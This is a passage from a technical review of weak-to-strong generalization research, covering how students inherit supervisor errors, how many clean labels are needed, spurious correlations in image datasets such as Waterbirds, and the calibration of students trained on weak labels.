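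The inputs, the weak labels, the trained student and any other student trained on these labels are the same in both worlds, and so is every comparison between them. A procedure that uses no clean labels must therefore give the same answer in both worlds, or give each answer with the same probability if it involves chance, and in at least one world it will be wrong at least half the time. More unlabelled data does not help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited supply.

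Anyone who trusts the supervisor to be better than chance could rule out the second world, because its target is the opposite of the first world's and the supervisor's labels run against it. Li and Cai give another example in which this assumption rules out neither world. The target is *u* + *v* + 2*z* in one world and *u* + *v* − 2*z* in the other. One supervisor can use only *u* and another only *v*, and each has learned the best possible weight for its feature. Both have an error of 5 in both worlds. The student can output only multiples of *u* − *v* + 2*z*, and its floor is 3.33 in both worlds. Trained on the first supervisor's labels, it has an error of 4.83 in the first world and 7.5 in the second, so it does slightly better than its supervisor in one and much worse in the other. Someone who knew the supervisors' errors, the student's floor and how the supervisors had been trained still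 could not tell whether the student had improved on its supervisor or done worse.

These are worst cases. Disagreement may still usually go with improvement among real models, as it did in the molecule experiments, but that pattern depends on an assumption about the target that the unlabelled data cannot test. The natural assumption is that the student can represent the target. The gain then equals the misfit and can be found without clean labels, but the student's actual error remains unknown. For example, if the two possible targets are *u*/2 and −*u*/2, the gain is 1 either way, but the student's error is 3.25 for one and 7.25 for the other.

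Comparing several supervisors does not reveal all of their errors. Where two disagree, at least one is wrong, but an error that all of them share causes no disagreement.

### What sets the number of clean labels

A few clean labels can settle what unlimited unlabelled data cannot. Let *g* be the supervisor's answer to a question, *s* the student's and *y* the correct one. Expanding the squares gives

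gain = average of (*g*² − *s*²) − 2 × average of *y*·(*g* − *s*)

Unlabelled questions are enough for the first average, so clean labels are necessary only for the second, which is a single number. In the first pair of worlds, one noise-free clean label is enough to tell the two worlds apart, because their correct answers always have opposite signs.

Questions that the student and supervisor answer the same way contribute nothing to either average, so labelling only their disagreements is enough to measure the gain. It is not enough to find the errors the student inherited.

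The number of clean labels needed depends on several things, starting with the size of the gain relative to the scatter in the labelled products. The number scales with the inverse square of the gain, so confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels.

With several supervisors, the number of clean labels needed also depends on how different the comparisons are. In Li and Cai's simulations, when all the comparisons were duplicates of one another, about 100 to 110 clean labels were enough to get the sign of every gain right nine times out of ten, whether there were 2 comparisons or 256. When the comparisons were independent, the number rose from 175 labels for 2 comparisons to 749 for 256, which is only about four times as many labels for 128 times as many comparisons.

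Deciding how much weight to give each supervisor is a different task, which only requires locating the target along the directions in which the candidate students differ. Three supervisors produce three students, which differ in at most two independent directions, so the clean labels are needed to estimate only two numbers, even if the student's network has a million features. Exact equations for how the supervisors were trained can reduce the task further, but nobody has such equations for large language models.

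The calculation assumes that the clean labels cover the inputs that matter. If 1% of inputs belong to a rare kind, 100 randomly drawn labels will include none of that kind 37% of the time. Li and Cai show that two sets of students can have the same average overlaps between students but require very different numbers of labels, because in one set the differences are concentrated on rare inputs. The clean labels must also be correct on average for every kind of input. If the experts who provide them share a bias, the estimate converges on the target plus that bias.

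Weak labels stop being useful once there are enough clean ones. Li and Cai find that combining weak and clean labels beats any method that uses the clean labels alone, provided that the clean labels are few relative to the complexity of the target and some mixture of the supervisors comes close to the target. The medical images in the previous section fit this pattern.

### The most accurate supervisor may be the wrong one

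Suppose two supervisors have unrelated errors. The first has an error of 100.01, of which the student can represent only 0.01. The second has an error of 1.01, of which the student can represent 1. The second supervisor's own answers have about a hundredth of the error of the first's, but its student ends up 1 above its error floor, compared with 0.01 for the first supervisor's student.

These figures follow a construction that Li and Cai use to show that weighting supervisors by accuracy can be arbitrarily bad for the student. The supervisors' combined answers are most accurate when the second supervisor gets 99% of the weight, but this leaves the student's error about 0.98 above its floor. The best weights for the student give 99% to the first supervisor and leave the student's error about 0.01 above the floor.

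Averaging supervisors can mislead in the same way. If one supervisor errs by *u* + *v* and another by *u* − *v*, their average errs by *u*, which halves the squared error from 2 to 1. A student that cannot represent *v* gains nothing from this, because it drops *v* and is left with the error *u* whether it learns from either supervisor or from their average. Now suppose the second supervisor errs by 2*v* instead. Its squared error is 4, and no weighted average of the two supervisors has a lower error than the first alone. The student, however, should learn only from the second supervisor, because it cannot represent any of that supervisor's error.

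Choosing by the gain does not solve the problem. In the earlier world where the target is *u*/2 + *v*, suppose there is a second supervisor with the labels −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The first supervisor's student has a gain of −1 and a PGR of −0.44, while the second's has a gain of 3 and a PGR of 0.29. Yet the first student's error is 4.25 and the second's is 8.25. The second supervisor was so bad that its student improved on it and still had the larger error. PGR compares each student with its own supervisor, so it can rank students of different supervisors in the wrong order.

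In this example the safest choice is to mix the two sets of labels equally. The errors on *u* largely cancel, and the student's error falls to 2.25 in both worlds. That is lower than either supervisor's error and close to the 2 that the ideal mixture would achieve. The ideal mixture gives the first supervisor five eighths of the weight in one world and three eighths in the other, so finding it requires clean labels to tell which world is real.

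All of Li and Cai's experiments use artificial data, so it is an open question how often accuracy is a misleading guide to a real supervisor's value to the student. In one experiment, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors pointed in no particular direction and 0.34 when the errors had more structure.

### Refining the labels first

In label refinement, developers have the strong model improve the weak labels before it trains on them. The model receives some examples with weak labels in its prompt, writes new answers, and then trains on those. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that this generally does not remove the supervisor's bias.

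They model a language model's answers as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as different personas or ways of solving a problem. Adapting the model to a task changes how often each concept is used, but not the concepts themselves. The weak labels come from the right mixture of concepts, but the weak model carries out each one imperfectly. An estimator is consistent if its error shrinks to zero as the data grow without limit. Within this model, neither ordinary training on weak labels nor label refinement is consistent.

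For ordinary training, the reason is similar to the one in the linear case. The strong model starts with the wrong mixture and the weak labels are biased within each concept, so a compromise between the two generally stays biased. In the linear case too, the student's error ends up ‖*Pe*‖² above its floor, even though the formulas assume unlimited weak labels.

Refinement fails for another reason. The strong model has to infer which concept the weak examples illustrate, and it sometimes infers the wrong one. If it recognises the intended persona 90% of the time, about 10% of the new labels come from some other persona, and relabelling ten times as many questions doesn't reduce that share. The error can be small if the concepts are easy to tell apart, or large if the weak model's bias makes its answers look like a different concept.

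An inconsistent method can still outperform the supervisor, and refinement often works better than ordinary training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Somerstep and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from ordinary training on weak models' answers. Training on refined labels worked better, but not as well as training on answers from a more capable model.

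The team also constructed a consistent method to show that the remaining error is avoidable. It estimates the concepts from the strong model's own answers and the mixture from the weak labels, then matches the two lists and combines them. The matching succeeds only if the weak model's version of each concept is closer to its true counterpart than to any other, and the team warns that the method may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a small test, the team tried to teach GPT-4o mini a persona using labels from four weaker models. Ordinary training made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved the accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. A simplified version of the new method, which sorted the strong model's answers into clusters and trained on the cluster closest to the weak labels, preserved the accuracy and transferred the persona. However, a persona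 is an easy case because it shows in the style of almost every answer.

### Squared loss, linearity and fixed features

The exact split of the error depends on three assumptions, and the language-model experiments violate all of them.

#### Squared loss

Accuracy on yes-or-no questions depends only on which side of a threshold an answer falls, so a student can inherit a numerical error without getting any answers wrong. The two parts of the error therefore can't be converted into a copying rate. Charikar and colleagues note that in their theorem, when the student can represent the target, projection can only bring it closer to the truth, so all its disagreement with the supervisor is useful. But in classification the kind of disagreement may matter, as it did in OpenAI's experiments with equally accurate labels.

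The need for clean labels doesn't depend on squared loss. If we score only the signs of the answers in the first pair of worlds, and flip a coin for the sign when the supervisor's answer is zero, the student is right half of the time in both worlds. The supervisor is right 62.5% of the time in one and 37.5% in the other. So the student loses 12.5 percentage points in one world and gains 12.5 in the other, and again only the target determines which.

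#### Linearity

Many students train with ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights that pulls their predictions towards zero. These students are still linear, but they no longer project, and the formulas gain an extra term. Li and Cai give an example in which the correct answer is 1 and the penalty makes the student output half of whatever label it receives. With clean labels, the student outputs 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25, so it does worse than a perfect supervisor. With a supervisor that wrongly answers 2, it outputs 1 and has no error. It then beats its strong ceiling, with a PGR of 1.33, because the penalty halves a label that was double the correct answer.

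*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) examines the general conditions under which a penalised student beats its supervisor. In the first setting, supervisor and student use the same features. The supervisor trains on correct answers with random noise added, the student trains on the supervisor's answers to new inputs, and each has its own penalty. The best penalty for the supervisor is the variance of the noise times the number of features divided by the number of training examples. With 500 features, 2,000 examples and a variance of 1, that is 0.25. A student can beat the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty is below this value. The supervisor has then fitted some of the noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can correct part of the resulting error. A student with more features than training examples can do this only under further conditions,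 and its penalty must be neither too small nor too large.

This student is in no way stronger than its supervisor. The gain comes entirely from the supervisor's bad tuning and would disappear with better tuning. An experimenter who puts little effort into training the supervisor can therefore record a gain that has nothing to do with the student's abilities.

In a second setting, the student's penalty is lighter along one direction, which represents something it learned in pretraining. If this direction is close enough to the target, the student can beat even a perfectly tuned supervisor. In the simulations, it never did so when the direction was only weakly related to the target.

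Linearity also fails if developers choose the penalty or the stopping point separately for each set of labels, as they normally would. The student's answers are then no longer a fixed linear function of its labels, so a student trained on a mixture of label sets may not give the same mixture of the answers from students trained on each set.

#### Fixed features

When OpenAI finetuned whole networks, the features changed during training, and so did the set of errors the student could represent. Moniri and Hassani analyse a simple case of this with small two-layer neural networks, where the target is the sum of an easy part and a hard part. They compare it to holding a conversation in a new language. The easy part is vocabulary and grammar, which are specific to that language, and the hard part is logical reasoning, which is useful everywhere.

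The supervisor starts from random weights and, after one training step on correct answers, learns the easy part but not the hard part. The student already has the hard part from pretraining. After one step on the supervisor's labels, the student's features align with both parts, although none of those labels contained the hard part. The theorem covers only this alignment after a single training step and does not give the student's final error.

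Moniri and Hassani note that this student may forget the hard part if it is trained too much on the supervisor's labels. A linear probe on fixed features avoids this risk because training it doesn't change the pretrained features.

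## Image classifiers with misleading backgrounds: accuracy for the worst-served group

A student's fixed features can express some of its supervisor's errors. For example, a supervisor may identify birds in photographs partly by the background, and a student whose features also encode the background can learn to do the same.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a dataset called Waterbirds, which places photographed birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images are very unevenly divided:

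| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A spurious correlation is a link between the label and a feature that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with why the label is correct. A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of these images, but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

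Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any group of test images, where the groups are defined by label and background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with correct labels, and it scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The average was high because it weighted each group by its share of the training set, in which only 5% of images have the unusual background. The network had also classified every training image correctly, even in the worst group, so the weakness appeared only on new images.

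When the labels are correct, balancing the groups is a common remedy. One method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. In a comparison published in *SAGE* (2026), this method scored 92.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 93.3% on average. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that a model retrained this way can still be susceptible to spurious correlations. Balancing still clearly helps when the labels are correct, but we can't assume the same when they are weak.

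### Two minority shares

Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when a supervisor trained on data like this labels images for a stronger student. Images with the unusual pairing, such as waterbirds on land, form the minority. Its share can differ between two sets of data:

- *m* is the minority share in the data that trained the supervisor;
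- *n* is the minority share in the unlabelled data that the supervisor then labels for the student.

Their theory uses linear models that predict a number. The correct number depends only on core features, which stand for the bird. Both models can represent it exactly, so the student's error floor is zero, unlike in most of Li and Cai's examples. The supervisor makes errors because it learned from a limited set of noisy examples and because its features mix the bird with the background. The student's features mix them less.

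Suppose the test is balanced, with half of its inputs from the minority, and the student represents the background in a completely different way from the supervisor. The average squared errors are then

supervisor error = *C* · [*k* + (½ − *m*)²·*D*]

student error = *C* · [1 + (*n* − *m*)²·*D* + *R*]

The parts are as follows:

- *C* is the difficulty of the supervisor's own learning problem: the variance of the noise in its training labels, times the number of core features, divided by the number of its training examples.
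- *k* is the supervisor's error from noisy labels. It equals 1 plus the number of background features the supervisor uses. For the student this falls to 1.
- *D* is the separation between the groups, as the supervisor's features represent them: the squared distance between the two groups' averages, divided by the variance within a group.
- (½ − *m*)²·*D* and (*n* − *m*)²·*D* are the errors due to the spurious correlation.
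- *R* is the error from the student's own limited data. It shrinks towards zero as the supervisor labels more inputs.

The two squared terms resemble the error in a fitted line's predictions, which is smallest near the middle of the data and grows further out. Similarly, the supervisor is most reliable on data with the same mix of inputs as its own training data. A student that cannot represent the supervisor's dependence on the background averages over it, using the mix of inputs in the student's own data. When *n* equals *m*, the student learns from the supervisor where it is most reliable and the spurious term disappears, but when *n* is far from *m*, it learns where the supervisor is least reliable.

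#### A student that more data cannot help

Liu and colleagues give the example of a supervisor trained with a minority share of 0.4 and a student with a share of 0.1. The supervisor's spurious term is (0.5 − 0.4)²·*D* = 0.01*D*, and the student's is (0.1 − 0.4)²·*D* = 0.09*D*. With unlimited student data, the gain is

gain = *C* · [(*k* − 1) − 0.08·*D*]

This is negative when *D* is greater than 12.5·(*k* − 1). With a single background feature, *k* is 2, so the student does worse than its supervisor once the groups' averages are more than about 3.5 standard deviations apart. More data cannot fix this, because limited data only adds to the student's error.

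Charikar and colleagues' theorem guarantees a gain when the student can represent the target and the test has the same mix of inputs as the student's training data. It doesn't cover this result because the student trained on 10% minority inputs and the test contains 50%.

The table applies the formulas to other shares, with *k* = 2, *D* = 20 and unlimited student data. Errors are in units of *C*.

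| Supervisor's minority share | Student's minority share | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.80 | −0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.05 | 1.00 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 6.05 | 5.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 5.05 | −3.05 |

With a heavily biased supervisor (0.05), balancing the student's data multiplies the student's error by five.

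#### When both models see the background alike

These figures are optimistic for the student because they assume no overlap between the two models' background features. In the general formula, the student's spurious term is the squared length of

(*n* − *m*)·**a** + (½ − *n*)·**b**

divided by the variance within a group. Here **a** is the gap between the groups in the supervisor's features, and **b** is the part of that gap that the student's features share. If the student shares all of it, **b** equals **a** and *n* cancels out. What remains is (½ − *m*)·**a**, the supervisor's own bias, and no choice of student data changes it.

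Between these extremes, the best share for the student differs from *m*. In simulations with a supervisor share of 0.1, the best student share rose from 0.10 to 0.34 as Liu and colleagues increased the separation between the groups in the student's features. Matching the supervisor's mix is therefore a good rule only when the two models represent the background differently.

### Balancing the data for a biased supervisor

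The experiments used four image datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Misleading feature | Minority share in the original training data |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background typical of the object | 0% |

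Liu and colleagues paired five pretrained image networks: ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE. They froze each network and trained only a final linear classification layer. In each of the ten pairs, the network with the higher accuracy on the dataset was the student and the other was the supervisor. They varied the minority group's share of the images the supervisor labelled, but kept the number of those images and the supervisor's own training data fixed. The test sets were always balanced. ImageNet-9 has no clear worst group, so they report only average accuracy for that dataset.

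When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data usually increased the gain, as expected. This held for average accuracy in 36 of 40 combinations of supervisor-student pair and dataset, and for worst-group accuracy in 29 of 30.

The effect reversed when the supervisor was trained on the original, biased data. On average across the pairs, students beat their supervisors on all four datasets when the students' data had the same bias. Raising the minority share of the students' data to one half reduced the gain in average accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations and the gain in worst-group accuracy in 22 of 30. Balancing the data thus usually hurt the groups it would normally help.

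Balancing the student's training data gives it many more examples of the rare groups, but when a biased supervisor provides the labels, it also adds many more systematic errors about those groups. Suppose the supervisor is right on 97% of majority images and 60% of minority images. If 5% of the student's images come from the minority, about 5% of its labels are wrong. If half do, 21.5% are wrong, and more than nine tenths of the wrong labels are on minority images. With correct labels, balancing would add the examples without the errors.

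A mismatch between the supervisor's data and the student's can also reduce the student's accuracy when nobody has planted a misleading feature. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label corrupted ones. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption. On three collections of wildlife, tissue and satellite images, where the supervisor's and student's data came from different places or times, students gained only about 1 percentage point on average, compared with about 12 points when both used ordinary photographs.

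### A larger gain can mean a worse student

In these experiments, each supervisor's accuracy stayed the same as the student's data changed, so a smaller gain meant a less accurate student. This does not always hold when the supervisors differ. In Li and Cai's example, the student with the larger gain also had the larger error.

In the table of errors above, the student with a share of 0.5 gains 1.00 over its supervisor whether the supervisor's share is 0.05 or 0.5, but the student's error is 5.05 in the first case and 1.00 in the second.

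The same separation appears in the real data. For one pair of networks on the face dataset, a balanced supervisor mattered far more than balanced data for the student. Liu and colleagues plot worst-group accuracies of roughly 30% to 60% with a biased supervisor and balanced student data, and roughly 80% to 93% with a balanced supervisor and student data that were only 0.5% minority. These ranges include the supervisors as well as the students.

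Both groups can have high error even when the gap between them is small. In Liu and colleagues' theory, a student trained on balanced data has equal errors on the majority and the minority if its background features do not overlap with the supervisor's, but a biased supervisor can still make both errors larger. (Equal error also differs from demographic parity, which compares how often each group receives a given label.) A tester therefore needs to measure worst-group accuracy for both supervisor and student, as well as the difference between groups.

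Worst-group accuracy is less precise than average accuracy because it comes from fewer images. The face test has 198 images per group, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The lowest of several such figures also tends to be low partly by chance.

### Retraining on the student's most confident answers

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require anyone to identify the groups:

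1. Train the student on the weak labels in the ordinary way.
2. Rank the training images by the student's confidence and keep only the most confident part, such as the top 40%.
3. Train the student again on the weak labels of those images, using generalised cross-entropy loss.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, introduced this loss. If *p* is the probability the student gives to the training label, then

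loss = (1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

where *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −ln *p*. At *q* = 1 it is 1 − *p*, which is proportional to the mean absolute error.

The setting *q* controls how strongly training responds to labels to which the student assigns low probability. Training weights each example by *p*^(*q* − 1) when it adjusts the model to increase *p*. If the student gives a label a probability of only 0.05, cross-entropy gives that example a weight of 20, which is useful if the label is right and harmful if it is wrong. The weight is about 2.5 with *q* = 0.7, and every example has a weight of 1 with *q* = 1.

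Weighting examples equally, as mean absolute error does, makes learning slow. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 categories, Zhang and Sabuncu found that a network trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% accuracy after seven passes through the data, while one trained with mean absolute error never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 passes. An intermediate *q* keeps some of the tolerance to noise and loses less speed.

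Liu and colleagues prove their mathematical guarantees by assuming that errors do not depend on the input once the correct label is known. Errors that follow the background violate this assumption, so the guarantees do not explain why the loss helps here. They also note that earlier work found the same loss amplified the bias on data with correct labels and a spurious correlation. They argue that their case is different because they apply the loss only to weak labels on which the student is confident.

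#### What the selection removes

When the supervisor was biased and the student's data was balanced, the highest-confidence images came almost entirely from the majority, and nearly all of them had correct labels. Selecting these images lowers the minority share of the student's data, bringing it closer to the minority share of the supervisor's data. Removing most of the rare groups' images from the second round of training thus improves accuracy on those groups.

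Liu and colleagues tested the image selection and the loss separately. On Waterbirds with a biased supervisor, using all the images instead of just the high-confidence ones reduced worst-group accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, while replacing the loss with ordinary cross-entropy reduced it by 2.4 points. With a balanced supervisor and biased student data, the loss had the larger effect, at 5.2 points compared with 3.6 for the selection.

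#### Results and failures

The team compared the retrained students with ordinary ones in 70 cases, covering both kinds of mismatch. It left out pairs in which the stronger network changed from one setting to another. Average accuracy improved in 67 of the 70 cases. Worst-group accuracy rose by a mean of 21.1% on Waterbirds, 3.8% on BFFHQ and 7.7% on BG-COCO. These gains are relative to the ordinary student's accuracy, so a gain of 21.1% would take a student from 60% to about 73%. The Waterbirds figure combines a gain of about 32% with a biased supervisor and one of about 10% with a balanced supervisor.

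Retraining lowered average accuracy in three cases, by 1.4% on BFFHQ and by 3.1% and 3.5% on BG-COCO. All three had a biased supervisor and balanced student data, the setting where the selection matters most. MAE was one of the two networks each time, but pairs with MAE also had some of the largest improvements on ImageNet-9, so MAE alone does not explain the failures. The count of 67 covers only average accuracy. For the worst group, Liu and colleagues report means, which could hide more cases where retraining lowered accuracy.

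On Waterbirds, the method's relative gain in worst-group accuracy was also 3.4 to 3.9 percentage points higher than that of OpenAI's auxiliary confidence loss. Both methods rely on the student's own predictions, but the auxiliary loss reinforces those predictions on every image, including those where the student has learned the supervisor's bias.

The remedy has two settings, *q* and the proportion of images to keep. Liu and colleagues tried several values of each, and they describe taking validation data from the balanced test set where necessary. A developer who does not know the groups would have no balanced set and have to choose the settings another way.

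### Frozen image features and language models

Liu and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they trained only the last layer of each student on the weak labels. The other layers were frozen, so they represented birds and backgrounds just as they had after pretraining. Finetuning a whole language model also changes its features, which might make a misleading feature more prominent or help the model separate it from the relevant ones. The theory covers neither possibility, and they leave such training to future work.

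Language models also learn spurious correlations when developers train all their weights. Sagawa and colleagues finetuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "never" and "nobody" were much more common in the contradictions. The model was accurate on 82.5% of examples on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) gives a more recent example, in agents trained by reinforcement learning to choose between tools. In training, the factual questions carried a pair of answer tags and usually required a web search, while the mathematics questions required running code. When the researchers added the same tags to a mathematics question, the agent used web search. The tags misled the agent in the same way that the water behind a bird can mislead an image classifier. Neither of these experiments had a weak supervisor,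 so they do not show whether a student would inherit such a habit from one.

Jeon and colleagues used language models as both supervisor and student. The two models' data came from different reviewers in one task and from medical examinations in different countries in another. In all five pairings the student did better than its supervisor, by 0.3 to 4.6 percentage points. This suggests that a mismatch between the models' data need not be as damaging as it was with corrupted photographs. The team did not plant a spurious correlation or vary its strength, so the effect of minority shares remains an open question.

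*Trust Functions* applies a similar remedy to language models. It trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal states whether each weak label is correct, and keeps only the labels that seem reliable. If the supervisor is least reliable on a rare group, a good filter will remove much of that group, as the confidence-based selection did with birds. Average accuracy would not show whether the student still performs well on that group. Computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing which feature defines the groups. The Waterbirds researchers knew this because they chose the backgrounds, but in ordinary text nobody may have noticed the misleading feature.

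## Whether the student's confidence can be trusted

Liu and colleagues corrected for misleading backgrounds by keeping the images on which the student was most confident. This worked because most of those images had correct weak labels. With other label errors, a student can have low confidence even when all its answers are correct, or high confidence in wrong answers.

### Measuring confidence

Suppose a student answers 100 yes-or-no questions and states its confidence in each answer:

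| Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each row weighted by its number of questions. Here it is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.07. Real models produce many different confidence values, so testers group them into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and the ECE depends partly on which bins they choose.

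The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At a confidence of 0.95, a right answer adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. This student's Brier score is 0.177.

Coverage is the share of questions that the student answers when it withholds its least confident answers. This student is 77% accurate at full coverage, 80% at 80% coverage and 85% at 40% coverage.

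A second student that is also right on 77 questions but always states a confidence of 0.77 has a perfect ECE of 0 and the same Brier score as the first, 0.177. Yet its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to accept, so its expected accuracy is 77% at any coverage. AUC, the measure from the medical-image experiments, can also be applied to confidence. It is then the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first student's AUC is 0.61, and the second's is 0.5.

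ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. For the first student this is 0.82 − 0.77 = 0.05, which is less than its ECE because the student was underconfident in the last row. The language models in that paper became more overconfident as one of the tasks got harder.

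Stated confidence can rank answers well and still be far too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found this with three ways of asking AI agents for their confidence. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models were overconfident on average on MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 59.6 percentage points. Even Claude Sonnet 5 had a gap of 10.1 points. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.108, so almost all of that error must be overconfidence. None of these models was a weak-to-strong student, so weak labels are not the only cause of overconfidence.

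### Calibrated to the wrong labels

A student trained on weak labels learns how often a label occurs, which may differ from how often it is correct. Suppose every question has a definite answer, 20% of the labels are wrong, and the student fits the labels perfectly. The result depends on whether the errors are random flips or follow a pattern that the student can recognise:

| | Random flips | Systematic errors |
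|---|---:|---:|
| Student's confidence | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| True accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| ECE against weak labels | 0 | 0 |
| ECE against clean labels | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Overconfidence | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Brier score against weak labels | 0.16 | 0 |
| Brier score against clean labels | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| True accuracy at 50% coverage | 100% | 80% |

If a weak supervisor flips 20% of labels at random, the student learns to give its answers a probability of 0.8, even though they are always right. If the supervisor's errors are systematic instead, the student reproduces them with complete confidence. Both students look perfectly calibrated when measured against the weak labels. Against clean labels, both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.2, but the first is underconfident and the second is overconfident.

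Choosing a student by its Brier score on held-out weak labels can favor one whose confidence is less accurate. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a student that is always right and reports a confidence of 1.0 scores 0.20 on the weak labels, worse than the 0.16 of the student that reports 0.8, even though it would score a perfect 0 on clean labels.

Underconfidence from random flips is easy to correct if the flip rate *r* is known. By the earlier formula for random flips, a student's confidence of *q* should be corrected to (*q* − *r*) / (1 − 2*r*). With *r* at 0.2, a confidence of 0.8 becomes 1. The same correction would not remove systematic errors.

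Many systematic errors are only partly predictable. Suppose a rule wrongly labels 70% of a recognisable kind of complaint as positive and correctly labels the rest as negative, and nothing in the text shows which label a complaint will get. A student that fits these labels calls all of these complaints positive with a confidence of 0.7. It is wrong every time, whereas the rule was right 30% of the time. But the student is less confident here than on reviews with consistent labels, so a confidence threshold could catch the mistakes. If the rule mislabelled all of these complaints, the student's confidence would not reveal the mistakes.

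### What the student inherits from the supervisor's confidence

Many supervisors, including OpenAI's, provide probabilities instead of firm labels. A student that matches these probabilities learns the supervisor's confidence along with its answers. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out to bound how far the student's calibration can differ from the supervisor's in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

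They use marginal calibration error, which checks the probability of every possible answer, including those the model did not choose:

*M* = sum over answers *i* of the average of |*fᵢ* − P(*i* is correct, given *fᵢ*)|

Here *fᵢ* is the probability the model assigns to answer *i*. The sum lies between 0 and 2, and on yes-or-no questions it is twice the ECE.

Ordinary training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities. On a single question this is the sum over answers of *w*·ln(*w*/*s*), where *w* is the supervisor's probability for an answer and *s* the student's. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If *d* is its average over all questions, the theorem is

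*M*(supervisor) − 2√(1 − e^(−*d*)) ≤ *M*(student) ≤ *M*(supervisor) + 2√(1 − e^(−*d*))

As *d* approaches zero, the bounds converge to the supervisor's calibration error. Yao and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid combining a poorly calibrated supervisor with a student that imitates it closely.

The bounds are loose unless the models nearly agree. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 on every question and the student gives it 0.85, *d* is about 0.009, and the theorem allows their ECEs to differ by up to 0.095. At *d* = 0.1 it allows a difference of 0.31, so if the supervisor's ECE is 0.05, the student's could be anywhere from 0 to 0.36.

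Yao and colleagues similarly bound the student's error relative to the correct answers. Their bound implies that a student can improve on its supervisor only if the two disagree, although training is designed to reduce disagreement. Disagreement also widens the calibration bounds, so they are least informative for the students that might have improved most.

#### A gap in the proof

Calibration depends on how often an answer is correct among all the questions to which the model gives the same probability, but the proof uses the true probability for each individual question instead. A model can be perfectly calibrated without knowing these individual probabilities, like a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

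Because of this substitution, the theorem can fail for ordinary calibration error. Suppose half of all questions have the answer "yes" and the supervisor always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated. The student gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 when the answer is yes and 0.49 when it is no. It is always right but its confidence is always 0.51, so its ECE is 0.49. The theorem's upper bound is 0.014, because the two models' probabilities are almost identical.

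The argument does bound the average distance between a model's probabilities and the true probability for each question. A student that copies its supervisor exactly has the same ECE, but a near-copy can have a very different one. The Brier score is more stable. If two models' probabilities never differ by more than 0.01, their Brier scores can't differ by more than 0.02. In the example, the score falls only from 0.25 to 0.24.

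#### Calibration in small language models

Yao and colleagues tested how well models from the GPT-2 series and from Pythia, a family of open models, could tell which of two replies to a prompt was the preferred, harmless one. They trained the supervisors on 4,000 pairs with clean labels and the students on 4,000 pairs with weak labels, and tested both on another 4,000 pairs.

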